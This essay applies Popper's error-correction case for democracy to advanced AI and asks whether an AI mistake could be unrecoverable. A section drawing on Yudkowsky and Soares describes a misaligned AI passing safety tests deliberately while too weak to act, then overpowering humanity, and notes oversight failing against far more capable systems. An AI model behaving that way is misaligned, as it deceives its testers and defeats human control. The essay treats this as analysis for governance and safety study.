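# Irreversible mistakes and the error-correction argument for democratic control of advanced AI

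## What is the error-correction argument for democratic control of AI?

The error-correction argument is that people should prefer open, democratic societies because those societies find and repair their mistakes better than closed ones. Applied to artificial intelligence, it is a reason to want democracies to lead the development of the most advanced systems and write the rules for them. Its premise is that nobody knows in advance what advanced AI will do or what people ought to do with it, so it makes sense to judge a political system by how well it corrects its mistakes. The argument does not depend on voters being wise or democratic countries holding the right values.

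The argument comes mainly from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) by Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his account of how science works. Since 2024, a former AI researcher, a former American secretary of state and a pair of academics have each applied a version of it to AI. Its one weak point is that it requires someone to be left after a mistake who can correct it, which Popper seldom had to worry about.

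### Who should rule, and how to get rid of them

Popper wrote the book in New Zealand and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, called it his "war effort". An open society, in his sense, is one in which people can criticise rulers and policies freely and replace them without violence. He contrasted it with the closed society, where custom and authority decide. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, describes the sharp distinction Popper drew between members of a closed society, who treat their laws as magical taboos, and members of an open one, who treat them as human arrangements that they may discuss and change.

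Popper thought political philosophers had been wrong, for more than two thousand years, to ask who should rule. Plato answered that the best should, and Marx that the workers should. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, proposed asking instead how to set up a state so that its people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. By that test there are only two kinds of state, those where people can do this and those where they can't. The usual labels for them are "democracy" and "dictatorship", though even the German Democratic Republic called itself democratic. Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, added that the labels are not worth arguing over.

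The change of question rests on fallibilism, the view that any belief, however well supported, may be wrong. Popper took this view from his philosophy of science. He argued that a failed test can refute a theory but no number of successful tests can prove one, so scientists make progress by exposing their theories to criticism and dropping the ones that fail. A policy is also a guess about what will happen. Since nobody can tell beforehand which guesses are wrong, people must remain able to criticize all of them, including those that the government and most of the public feel sure about.

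Majorities can be wrong too. Popper did not claim that a majority vote is usually right, and he pointed out that the Athenians knew their assembly could hand a popular leader the powers of a tyrant. But voters can judge a government after living under it. They can tell that their pensions are too small to live on, even if they could not design a pension system.

The power to dismiss a government then helps correct mistakes in two ways. First, as Popper put it in 1987, a government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and it loses that incentive once it knows that nobody can easily oust it. Second, a party that has lost badly has to ask itself why. Popper preferred two-party systems because, where coalitions govern, voters cannot tell whom to blame, and a party that loses a few per cent of its vote can carry on as before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy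 objects that American government, one of his models, is usually divided between the parties, which makes blame hard to assign there too. The objection is fair, and it applies beyond electoral systems, because elections correct mistakes only to the extent that people can trace a bad result to somebody's decision.

Popper accepted that majorities may make many mistakes, but he held that no majority, however large, is entitled to vote for dictatorship and give up the rule of law that lets citizens dismiss their governments. This exception fits the rest of his theory because later majorities can reverse an ordinary bad choice, but a vote for dictatorship takes away their power to do so.

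### Small reforms, and the dictator who hears no complaints

Besides the removal of bad rulers, Popper's account covers how a government should make changes. He set out this part in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. In the lecture, the "Utopian engineer" first draws a blueprint of the ideal state and then rebuilds society to match. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, a method of reform by small, separate changes, each of which people can judge by its results and adjust.

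His examples are deliberately ordinary: a health or insurance scheme, an arbitration court, a school reform. These are blueprints for single institutions, and he remarked that when one goes wrong it does limited damage. He also thought that societies constantly run such experiments without calling them that, such as introducing a new tax, reforming the penal system or, on a smaller scale, opening a shop.

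Changing one institution at a time lets people see what each change did. If a government rebuilds the schools, the courts and the tax system in the same year and crime goes up, nobody knows which reform to undo. Popper rejected the comparison a Utopian engineer might make between planning a whole society and planning a whole factory on paper. Mechanical engineers can plan a factory this way, he argued, only because earlier engineers built models, made all kinds of mistakes and corrected them bit by bit. A large design is safe only within the range of that experience, and in his view nobody had any such experience of redesigning a society.

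He also wanted reformers to fight the worst evils rather than pursue the highest good. His reasons were partly moral and partly about evidence. People who suffer under a policy can say so, and others can check their claims, but nobody can report on an ideal society from experience.

That makes complaint the main source of information about whether a policy works, which leads to the best argument in the 1940 lecture. Suppose a benevolent dictator wants to know whether a measure he took for his people's good has had the effect he intended. The people living under it know, but authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so they keep quiet and he can hardly find out whether he is doing good or harm. If he is also a Utopian, his position is worse, because rebuilding a society inconveniences a great many people for a long time. He has to ignore most of their complaints to get anything built, and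 in suppressing the unreasonable objections he also suppresses the reasonable ones.

According to the error-correction argument, even a well-meaning and clever dictator would still be ignorant. Anyone who wants a small group of good people to take charge of a dangerous technology therefore has to explain how that group would learn that it had made a mistake.

Soviet farming shows how much harm this ignorance can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the collectivisation of agriculture as a case that fits Popper's description of Utopian engineering: leaders imposed a central plan to remake the countryside and ruthlessly suppressed criticism, production fell steeply, and some ten million people died from famine and killing. Yet when Popper wrote *The Open Society*, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, and the 1940 lecture mentions Russia among the places where the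 piecemeal method had succeeded. The full horrors were not yet widely known, and he later became an unambiguous opponent of Soviet communism. Even so, if Popper could misclassify such a large case, other people will find it hard to apply his distinction to events they are living through.

Cornelissen's deeper complaint is that Popper's "scientific" politics is a method for choosing means and doesn't explain how people could reason their way to better ends. Popper held that facts can never settle what people ought to want. An experiment can show whether a school reform raises literacy, but not that literacy is worth having. Cornelissen argues that without an account of how to reason about ends, the distinction between piecemeal and Utopian reform is hard to maintain, and Popper's own commitments start to look like mere decisions. Popper could answer that people agree about misery more readily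 than about ideals, and that this agreement is enough to work with. It probably is for insurance and courts, but the gap becomes more serious when someone applies the argument to a technology that might settle which values prevail.

### The step to AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the error-correction argument for democratic control of AI in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China, for military and safety reasons among others. By superintelligence he means AI systems much smarter than the smartest human scientists, running in enormous numbers. He writes that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". He does not claim that democracies have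 better values. In support, he quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's line about time having "upset many fighting faiths", from his dissent in a 1919 American free-speech case.

This argument extends Popper's fallibilism from a ruler's measures to his aims. Popper's dictator does not know whether his measures serve his aims, and Aschenbrenner worries that the aims themselves may be wrong and that a ruler with superintelligence could impose them permanently. He argues that past dictatorships always ended because rulers depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them. Robotic forces would obey without fail, and AI could check each citizen for disloyalty. The result would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can displace one set of rulers, values or institutions.

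A benevolent dictator might use the same tools, mass surveillance and the near-perfect lie detection that Aschenbrenner imagines, to find out what people think of his policies without ever letting them say it aloud. That would weaken Popper's point about information. His point about incentives would still hold, because the ruler could know exactly how unhappy everyone was and have no need to do anything about it.

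Situational Awareness also extends the argument from Popper's question of how a country should arrange its own government to Aschenbrenner's question of which countries should hold a technology that will affect all the others. People in those other countries cannot vote out the government in Washington. The extension needs a further premise, roughly that some country will make the first big mistakes with AI and that it should be one with a free press.

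Condoleezza Rice, who was American secretary of state under George W. Bush and now directs the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, has made almost exactly this argument. In February 2025 she told a television interviewer that AI's unknown dangers were one more reason for a democracy to win the race, according to Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*. She gave the fullest version that November on a podcast, Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*. She said that there will be mistakes and that "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where Congress will hold hearings and reporters will investigate. She expected China to hide its mistakes, as she said it did with Covid. She repeated the case to finance executives in 2026. Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice warns that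 the AI race between the United States and China will define the world order* (2026) reports her argument that nobody will ever be able to predict all the problems AI creates, so it is better for the work to happen in an open society.

Rice concludes from this that the United States should develop AI quickly and regulate it lightly, though her premises do not support that conclusion. Hearings and newspaper investigations can reveal a mistake, but correcting it will often require regulation. A safety rule for AI companies is a piecemeal experiment in Popper's sense, because lawmakers can try it, watch what happens and change it. The need for such rules is greater because, as Rice says in the same conversation with Stanford Engineering, private companies now lead the field. Voters cannot dismiss an AI company's management as they can a government, so their power to correct its mistakes depends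 on the strength of laws, courts and regulators.

The most careful recent statement of the argument is an academic paper, Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026). It defends markets and democracy as the right institutions even for a far future of transformative AI and space colonies. Error correction, for which it cites Popper, is one of its five arguments for democracy. Goldstein and Salib favour this argument partly because it avoids a standard objection. Many political scientists think that voters have little reason to inform themselves and so will not choose the best policies. On the error-correction view this does little harm, because voters only have to recognise that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out. Democracies can also improve the way they correct errors, by amending constitutions and changing voting systems.

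Goldstein and Salib think the argument may grow stronger as technology advances. The range of possible futures widens, so people will be less sure beforehand which policies are good. Bad policies could also last longer where nothing forces a change of rulers, for instance under a dictator with a greatly extended lifespan. They reason that both changes make a working method of correction more valuable.

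Goldstein and Salib's point about uncertainty is convincing, but their point about lock-in is harder to assess. If lock-in becomes easier, a society's ability to vote its rulers out becomes more valuable but also more likely to be lost. Goldstein and Salib reply that lock-in on the largest scale would require a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed. Regular elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to stop one from forming. These safeguards offer some defence against permanent rule, but less against an AI accident.

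### The argument in steps

Popper, Aschenbrenner, Rice, and Goldstein and Salib differ a good deal in what they want, but their reasoning fits one outline:

1. People will make mistakes about AI, including serious ones that nobody foresees.
2. Nobody can repair a mistake until somebody notices it and is free to say so.
3. Open societies notice their mistakes and repair them better than closed societies do.
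4. After the mistake, the society will still be there, and still able to act on what it has learned.
5. Therefore democracies should lead the development of advanced AI and govern it.

The first premise is fallibilism applied to a new technology, and few people on any side of the debate reject it. The second is close to common sense. The third is a factual claim about how governments behave, and the authors above support it mainly with a mechanism (complaint, dismissal, reform) and a few examples. Rice's comparison rests on one case, Covid. People can reasonably disagree about how large the democratic advantage is and whether it extends to every kind of mistake.

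The fourth premise is the one in dispute. Popper had little need to state it because he was writing about reforms to insurance and schools, and a country can survive a bad insurance scheme. But he included a version of it in *The Open Society* when he asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do "too much damage" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An election removes rulers after they have done damage, so it is a remedy only if their worst errors leave an electorate that can still vote.

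The fourth premise holds in one kind of disaster and fails in another. An *irreversible harm* is a loss that nobody can undo, suffered by a society that survives and can still learn from it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are an example. They killed nearly three thousand people, but a public commission then investigated how the government had missed the plot, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies. When Rice says she wants to avoid "an AI 9/11", she is describing a harm of this kind. It would be terrible, but the error-correction argument would still apply afterwards.

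An *unrecoverable mistake* is one that destroys the ability to correct it and any later mistake. It could do so through human extinction, permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or a regime that nobody can ever remove. A mistake can kill millions of people without being unrecoverable in this sense. Collectivisation did, and Soviet rule still ended. A permanent dictatorship would be unrecoverable even if it began without violence. It might even begin with a popular vote, though Popper argued that no majority should be able to make that choice.

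Critics of the fourth premise hold that AI makes unrecoverable mistakes a real possibility. Goldstein and Salib, who oppose this view, summarize it as "Small errors risk permanent catastrophe" and find it across a growing literature on AI and the long-term future. They list Aschenbrenner among the writers who hold it. The essay in which he relies on error correction also warns of a permanent dictatorship and of weapons that could bring about the catastrophe that the Cold War nearly caused.

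## What must be true of a mistake before it can be corrected?

Popper's case relies on survival, though he never listed it as a premise. In the 1940 lecture that leontrolski reproduces, he recommends reforming single institutions partly because, if such a reform goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". He kept the sentence unchanged in chapter 9 of *The Open Society And Its Enemies*.

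Popper's argument assumes that a society can survive its mistakes. His method consists of repeated experiments and continuous readjustment, so each experiment has to leave behind a society that can run the next one. Low risk also has the lesser benefit of making agreement easier. Popper calls small reforms less risky and "for this very reason less controversial", so that citizens can settle them by argument instead of force.

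Popper warns that a mistake could have repercussions grave enough to "endanger the will to future reforms", but he hardly considers that it could destroy the reformers themselves. He comes closest to this in his reply to Plato, whose philosopher-rulers treat a city as a canvas that they must wipe clean before they paint on it. Popper objects that the painter, his helpers and his standards of decency are part of the picture, so anyone who wiped the canvas clean would destroy himself and his plans too. He concludes that people have to rebuild society while it continues to function.

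Even so, Popper mostly expected sweeping failures to be damaging but not permanent. He imagined radicals botching a new society, wiping it out and starting again, without ever making progress. His historical example is Lenin, who brought back money, markets and private property after "war communism" had ended in economic breakdown. Russia survived that mistake, and a dictatorship corrected it.

Popper's defence of democracy contains a similar condition. He would accept a bad policy in a democracy over a wise tyranny, but only "as long as we can work for a peaceful change". He also argued that no ruler's power is unchecked, because even the worst tyrant depends on his secret police and his hangmen, so long as one man cannot gather enough physical power to dominate everybody else. The obedient robot soldiers Aschenbrenner describes might give one man that power.

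### Small reforms and recoverable ones

Popper treated small changes as safe. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, thinks Popper argued badly for this and put the boundary between safe and unsafe changes in the wrong place.

Alexander's first complaint is about Popper's claim that planners "cannot possess such knowledge" as they would need to redesign a society, because nobody has enough experience of planning on that scale. Alexander points out that this shows only that nobody has the knowledge yet, and that someone who tried might acquire it. He agrees with Popper anyway, because people did try and failed, above all in the Soviet Union. Planners there told undertakers how many coffins to make based on predicted deaths. If the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, the undertakers still had to make the other 200.

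This is a better argument than Popper's, but it depends on the experiment being over. Alexander can use Soviet planning as evidence because it ended and left people who could study it. If an experiment might leave nobody to study it, trying it is a poor way to find out whether it works.

Alexander also accuses Popper of a false dichotomy between tackling problems one at a time and reconstructing the whole of society. Solving one problem often makes another better or worse, so a sensible reformer would consider linked problems together. Alexander explains this with the "fitness landscape", an idea that the biologist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. Each possible combination of policies is a point on a map, and its height represents how well a society does under it. A reformer who takes only small steps uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, even if there is a much higher one across the valley.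 Alexander's alternative, "multifaceted" engineering, means changing several linked policies at once and accepting that things may get worse for a while. His examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Attlee's Labour government in Britain.

The New Deal and the postwar Labour government's programme in Britain were both large, but both left the means of correction in place, which counts against using a policy's size to judge whether its mistakes can be corrected. The Supreme Court struck down the New Deal's industrial codes in 1935. British voters removed Labour in 1951, and the Conservatives returned steel to private owners but kept the National Health Service. Changing so much at once did make it harder to learn what worked, as Popper would have predicted, and economists still argue about which parts of the New Deal helped.

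A society may not get across the valley, just as an evolving population whose fitness falls too far dies out before it reaches the next slope. Alexander does say that reformers should finish in a time and "at a cost that people are willing to bear", but people can willingly take a risk they have misjudged. Popper's argument can drop the requirement that reforms be small, as Alexander wants, only if something else ensures that the society gets across.

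### Nations that cannot wait for the results

Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, had seen this condition a century before Popper. In Henry Reeve's translation, the great advantage of the Americans is "being able to commit faults which they may afterward repair". That sentence comes from chapter XIV, where Tocqueville says that he is repeating himself. In the previous chapter he had attached a warning to the same thought: a democracy can learn the truth only by experience, and many peoples would perish while they waited for the results of their errors. (Newer editions number the two chapters 6 and 5 of the second part.)

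Someone in Philadelphia told Tocqueville that cheap spirits caused nearly all the crime in America. He asked why nobody taxed them, and heard that legislators feared a revolt and the loss of their seats. American statesmen answered such complaints by saying that people would in time feel the evil and learn from it what they needed. Tocqueville thought this was often true, but it means that people learn after the harm has happened.

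America could learn this way because it had no powerful neighbours. Tocqueville doubted that a lone republic in Europe would be as lucky. He wrote that after a century of self-government such a country would be richer and more populous than the despotic states around it, but that it would have risked conquest several times in the meantime. So he was praising democratic government in a particular situation, which he describes in chapter XIV as that of a community able to "await, without destruction" the general tendency of its laws.

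His own example of peoples who perish is a poor one. He blames the Native American nations he saw dying out for rejecting a remedy that any European could see, but settlers and the American government were taking their land. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), offers a scheme that fits the case better, sorting risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or everybody) and by whether the victims can endure the outcome or it is "terminal" for them. Its examples of local terminal outcomes include the annihilation of several Native nations. The United States survived its policy and could later regret it, while the nations it destroyed could do neither. So whether a mistake is survivable depends on whose survival is in question, and the people a democracy ruins may never have had a vote in it.

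Bostrom is mainly concerned with terminal risks to everybody, which he calls existential risks. Such a risk would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This overlaps with what the previous section called an unrecoverable mistake, though Bostrom's test is lost potential rather than the lost ability to correct, which is the test used here. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable by his definition, since humanity could eventually recover.

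He argues that societies learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error because these disasters have happened many times. With existential risks there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee new threats, take decisive preventive action, and accept some moral and economic sacrifice.

This is a problem for the error-correction argument, which rests on the premise that nobody can foresee which decisions are mistaken. Bostrom asks for foresight in exactly the cases where correction fails. If the premise is right, his remedy will be unreliable, but the danger remains. A fallibilist who says "we will fix it when we see it" has no answer to that danger, and people who trust a panel of experts to foresee the mistake don't quite have one either.

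Bostrom also gives an example of how a small-scale action can be dangerous. He counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first human-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The test was a single experiment at one site and reorganised no institutions. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people deciding whether to run the test could act only on what they knew then.

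### Five conditions

Popper, Tocqueville and Bostrom are each concerned with a different way in which correction can fail. Put together, and with the problem of blame from the previous section added, they suggest that people can correct a mistake when:

1. they survive it;
2. they notice it in time;
3. they can trace it to its cause;
4. they can undo it at a cost they can bear;
5. the institutions through which they correct mistakes are still intact.

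Mistakes often go unnoticed even without a catastrophe. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, mention the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings were used to set a threshold for safe exposure that was wrong. Kehoe dominated the field, so few others were in a position to find the error. The way research was organised made the error hard to notice, even though open societies are supposed to be good at preventing this.

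People may also see the harm and its cause and still miss the remedy. Alexander recounts that Soviet planners judged success by the quantity of raw materials used, so factories made chandeliers so heavy that they could pull out of the ceiling. Khrushchev correctly complained in 1957 that the planners were using the wrong measure, but his solution was to have the central planners set prices.

The fourth condition is about undoing the decision, since some of its results may be irreversible harms. A government can ban a drug that has killed people, but it can't bring them back. "Bearable" is a matter of degree. A country may keep a bad road layout for a century because moving the roads would cost more than the traffic does.

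The fifth condition can fail slowly. Knowledge Problem's *Repairable Mistakes*, an essay on Tocqueville, describes a society that weakens rights, centralises authority and punishes dissent until it has worn down its own ability to notice the next error, though no single step need look like the end of democracy. The condition can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that controlling a risk takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well as knowledge. A country could hold free elections and still lack the engineers or legal powers to act on what its voters have learned.

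The conditions fall into two groups, depending on whether a society that fails them can try again. A society that doesn't notice a mistake, misidentifies its cause or can't yet afford the remedy may still correct it later, perhaps generations later. It can't if nobody survives or the means of correction are permanently lost. The words "in time" in the second condition connect the two groups, because some mistakes can be left alone for thirty years without harm, while others become permanent before people have finished arguing about the evidence.

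### Collingridge's tests for a correctable decision

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology, applied Popper's fallibilism to the choice of machines and infrastructure. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his best-known point, a dilemma, using his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted the air pollution. By the time they understood the pollution well, so much else depended on the car that changing it was slow and expensive.

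Collingridge saw no hope in better prediction and advised people to choose technologies they could easily change their minds about. By his definition, as Croy quotes it, a decision is highly correctable when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, its costs are small, and they can eliminate those costs quickly and at little expense.

Genus and Stirling describe further tests. One is "control cost", the expense of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. Another is insensitivity to error. A technology is insensitive to error when a wrong choice makes little difference to the result and people can correct it soon. Collingridge also wanted decision-makers to keep several options open. He studied tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and found the same warning signs in them: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence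 on specialised infrastructure.

Collingridge's tests cover the second and fourth conditions thoroughly. They cover the first only by implication, since people survive a mistake that does little damage. Tracing gets less attention, though he insisted that people must know a technology is doing harm before they can control it. The fifth condition is largely missing. Collingridge pictures a controller who adjusts a technology in response to signals, and he assumes that the controller remains in charge, which is reasonable for a power station.

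A second difference matters more for the argument about democracy. Collingridge's tests all measure quantities, such as how much a mistake costs to fix and how long the fix takes. A planner can trade one against another, for instance by accepting a higher control cost in return for cheaper electricity. Survival, and the survival of the institutions that correct mistakes, are more like thresholds. Once a society has fallen below either of them, low costs elsewhere cannot make up for it.

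Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that in the early days of a technology nobody can estimate how much correctability is worth paying for. Future mistakes may be rare or trivial. If people knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to prefer the correctable option and might as well choose at random. Croy adds that when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach can be at least as reasonable. He concludes that people need some ability to predict, and that at least some of the options they develop should be correctable.

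Most of this is right, and it helps reconcile Collingridge and Bostrom. People don't need to know in detail how a technology will go wrong to justify the expense of keeping it reversible. It will often be enough to know roughly how bad the worst outcome is and whether its probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in a billion.

### The arithmetic of one final mistake

Suppose that each major decision about some technology carries a probability *p* of an unrecoverable mistake. A society then gets through one decision with probability 1 − *p*. If the risks are independent and *p* stays the same, it gets through *n* decisions with probability

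(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, that is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. The chance of survival falls below one half at the sixty-ninth decision. Other values give the following chances of getting through:

| Risk per decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | less than one in a billion |

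For a given *p*, a society that repairs ordinary mistakes in a week has the same chance of lasting as one that takes twenty years, because the formula does not include speed of repair. It also does not include press freedom or the date of the next election.

A society that gets 30% of its decisions wrong but always repairs them can expect about thirty mistakes in 100 decisions, and it is certain to survive each one. Faster repair would help it a great deal. If each mistake does harm for a year before anyone fixes it, the society suffers thirty years' worth of harm, and repairing twice as fast would reduce that to fifteen. Popper had this kind of society in mind, and the error-correction argument works well for it.

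A second society is much cleverer and gets only 5% of its decisions wrong, but one in five of those mistakes is unrecoverable. Its *p* is 1%, which gives it a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions. It makes one-sixth as many mistakes per decision as the first society but is far more likely to be ruined. Someone who compared their records after ten decisions would probably prefer the second, since there is a 90% chance that it would have made no unrecoverable mistake.

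The 1% is only an illustration. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". At the lower figure, a world that faced that risk three times would have about a 30% chance of avoiding war all three times. A nuclear war might leave survivors with working institutions, so Kennedy's estimate isn't strictly a value for *p*, but it suggests that 1% is not always a pessimistic guess.

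Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that *p* stays constant, but people may learn from smaller failures and reduce it. It also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain kind of decision is dangerous, and there is a 50% chance that every such decision carries a 2% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The average risk per decision is still 1%, but the chance of getting through a hundred of them rises to about 57%, because there is a 50% chance that they are all safe. The worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere was like this. Governments have carried out some two thousand nuclear tests since 1945, but they did not run that risk afresh each time.

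A defender of the error-correction argument can also reasonably reply that the probability *p* is the chance of making a mistake multiplied by the chance that it becomes unrecoverable before anyone repairs it. When a mistake develops slowly, like the gradual loss of rights in *Repairable Mistakes*, quick detection lowers the second probability, and a free press may be worth more than anything else a society has. But if the damage becomes permanent within hours, the press can't report it in time.

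## Could a single AI mistake put correction out of reach?

The best-known argument that a single AI mistake could put correction out of reach comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die*). The book argues that the first attempt to control such a system will probably fail, and that nobody will get a second attempt. The second claim is the one that threatens the error-correction argument, and it could be true even if the first attempt were likely to succeed.

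### Why the first real test could be the last

Companies make AI systems by training them on data and understand little of what goes on inside the result, so they learn how a system behaves mainly by testing it. They can safely test only systems too weak to overpower humanity, because people have to survive a failed test. A method of control may pass all of these tests before a company relies on it for a system, or for many systems together, strong enough to win a conflict with humanity. No earlier test covered that situation. If the method fails then, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead," as Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 article for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

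The earlier tests are weak evidence because a dangerous system might pass them deliberately. If it wants something its makers would not allow, and it reasons well, it will see that it is too weak to succeed and will behave itself. An obedient system also behaves itself, so the test can't tell the two apart. In a long essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

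His best example of an unrecoverable mistake is a small one. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. NASA had planned for such problems by designing the lander to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including the one that would have repaired the damage.

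Yudkowsky also uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops to meet it. Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940, and France fell. Yudkowsky writes that French soldiers could lose many skirmishes and learn from each, but the country could lose the war only once.

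In both cases, though, people outside the failure survived and could learn from it. NASA went on to land other spacecraft on Mars. Allied armies liberated France in 1944, and the French wrote a new constitution two years later. Yudkowsky accepts that when another probe, Mars Observer, was lost, humanity could try again even though the probe's managers could not. A superintelligence that defeated everybody would leave nobody to come to the rescue, so the analogies understate the danger he has in mind.

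They do little to show how likely it is. According to a Lawfare review, the book's thesis depends on how hard it is to align an AI system with human aims, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle these questions. The one-attempt argument explains why a certain kind of failure would count towards *p*, the probability of an unrecoverable mistake in the earlier arithmetic, but not how large *p* is.

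People could also lose control and survive. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a superintelligent system to which people have given limited authority to govern. Rost judges it by six requirements, including accountability and the ability of the governed to correct it or shut it down, and finds structural failures in four. Legislators, courts and auditors can normally check an institution independently of one another. Rost argues that these checks start to fail together when the institution is far more capable than its overseers, because they all require people who can judge what it is doing. Three of the five conditions for correction also require this, since people cannot reliably notice, trace or undo a mistake if they no longer understand the system that made it.

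### A release that nobody can take back

Some decisions about AI are already irreversible, though they don't threaten anyone's survival. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw that access the same day. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them, and the company can't get the copies back.

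Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) announced on 23 October that the model was available through the company's own services and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Moonshot therefore had less than two weeks to see how people used the model while it could still decide to withhold the weights.

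Amazon followed on 1 December, introducing its Ergo model as "fully open-weights" (Amazon, 2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported the next day that customers could download the model and run it on their own hardware. The licence lets them modify and redistribute it if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*). Amazon can sue people who break the policy if it can find them, but a lawsuit does not remove the model from their computers. Once people have downloaded Ergo or Kimi, neither an American election nor a Chinese government decree can recall their copies.

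Moonshot did take the precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, though the previous model had scored only 33%. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can try to train the missing skill back in.

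These releases fail only part of one of the five conditions. People will survive them. They can notice misuse, though it is harder to trace when the model runs on a stranger's machine. The decision to release a model cannot be undone, but people can limit its effects by repairing vulnerable software, prosecuting criminals and refusing to release the next model. Courts, legislatures and newspapers still work. The likely result is irreversible and perhaps serious harm, but not an unrecoverable mistake.

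That conclusion depends on what the model can do. Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own software-engineering test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. The gap was much wider on Amazon's test of very long tasks, where Ergo scored about 21% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73%. But Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on both tests. If that pattern continues, abilities that companies can still withdraw today will soon be permanently available. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a dangerous system has to get beyond its makers' control, but a company that published the system's weights would already have put it there.

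### Thirteen doublings between elections

Whether people can correct a mistake in time depends partly on how fast the technology changes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

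If the length doubles every *d* months, then over a term of *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

With *T* at 48 and *d* at 3.6 there are just over 13 doublings, and the factor is about 10,000. Starting from 27 hours, that would give a task of roughly 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work for one person. Small differences in the doubling time make very large differences to the result:

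| Doubling time | 2 years (US House) | 4 years (US president) | 5 years (longest UK parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 120-fold | 380-fold |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 32-fold |

The middle row is close to the pace between 2019 and 2025, when the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The recent pace seems to describe METR's own data fairly well. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% uncertainty in the doubling time would put the four-year factor anywhere from about 4,500 to 29,000, and nobody knows whether the trend will last four years.

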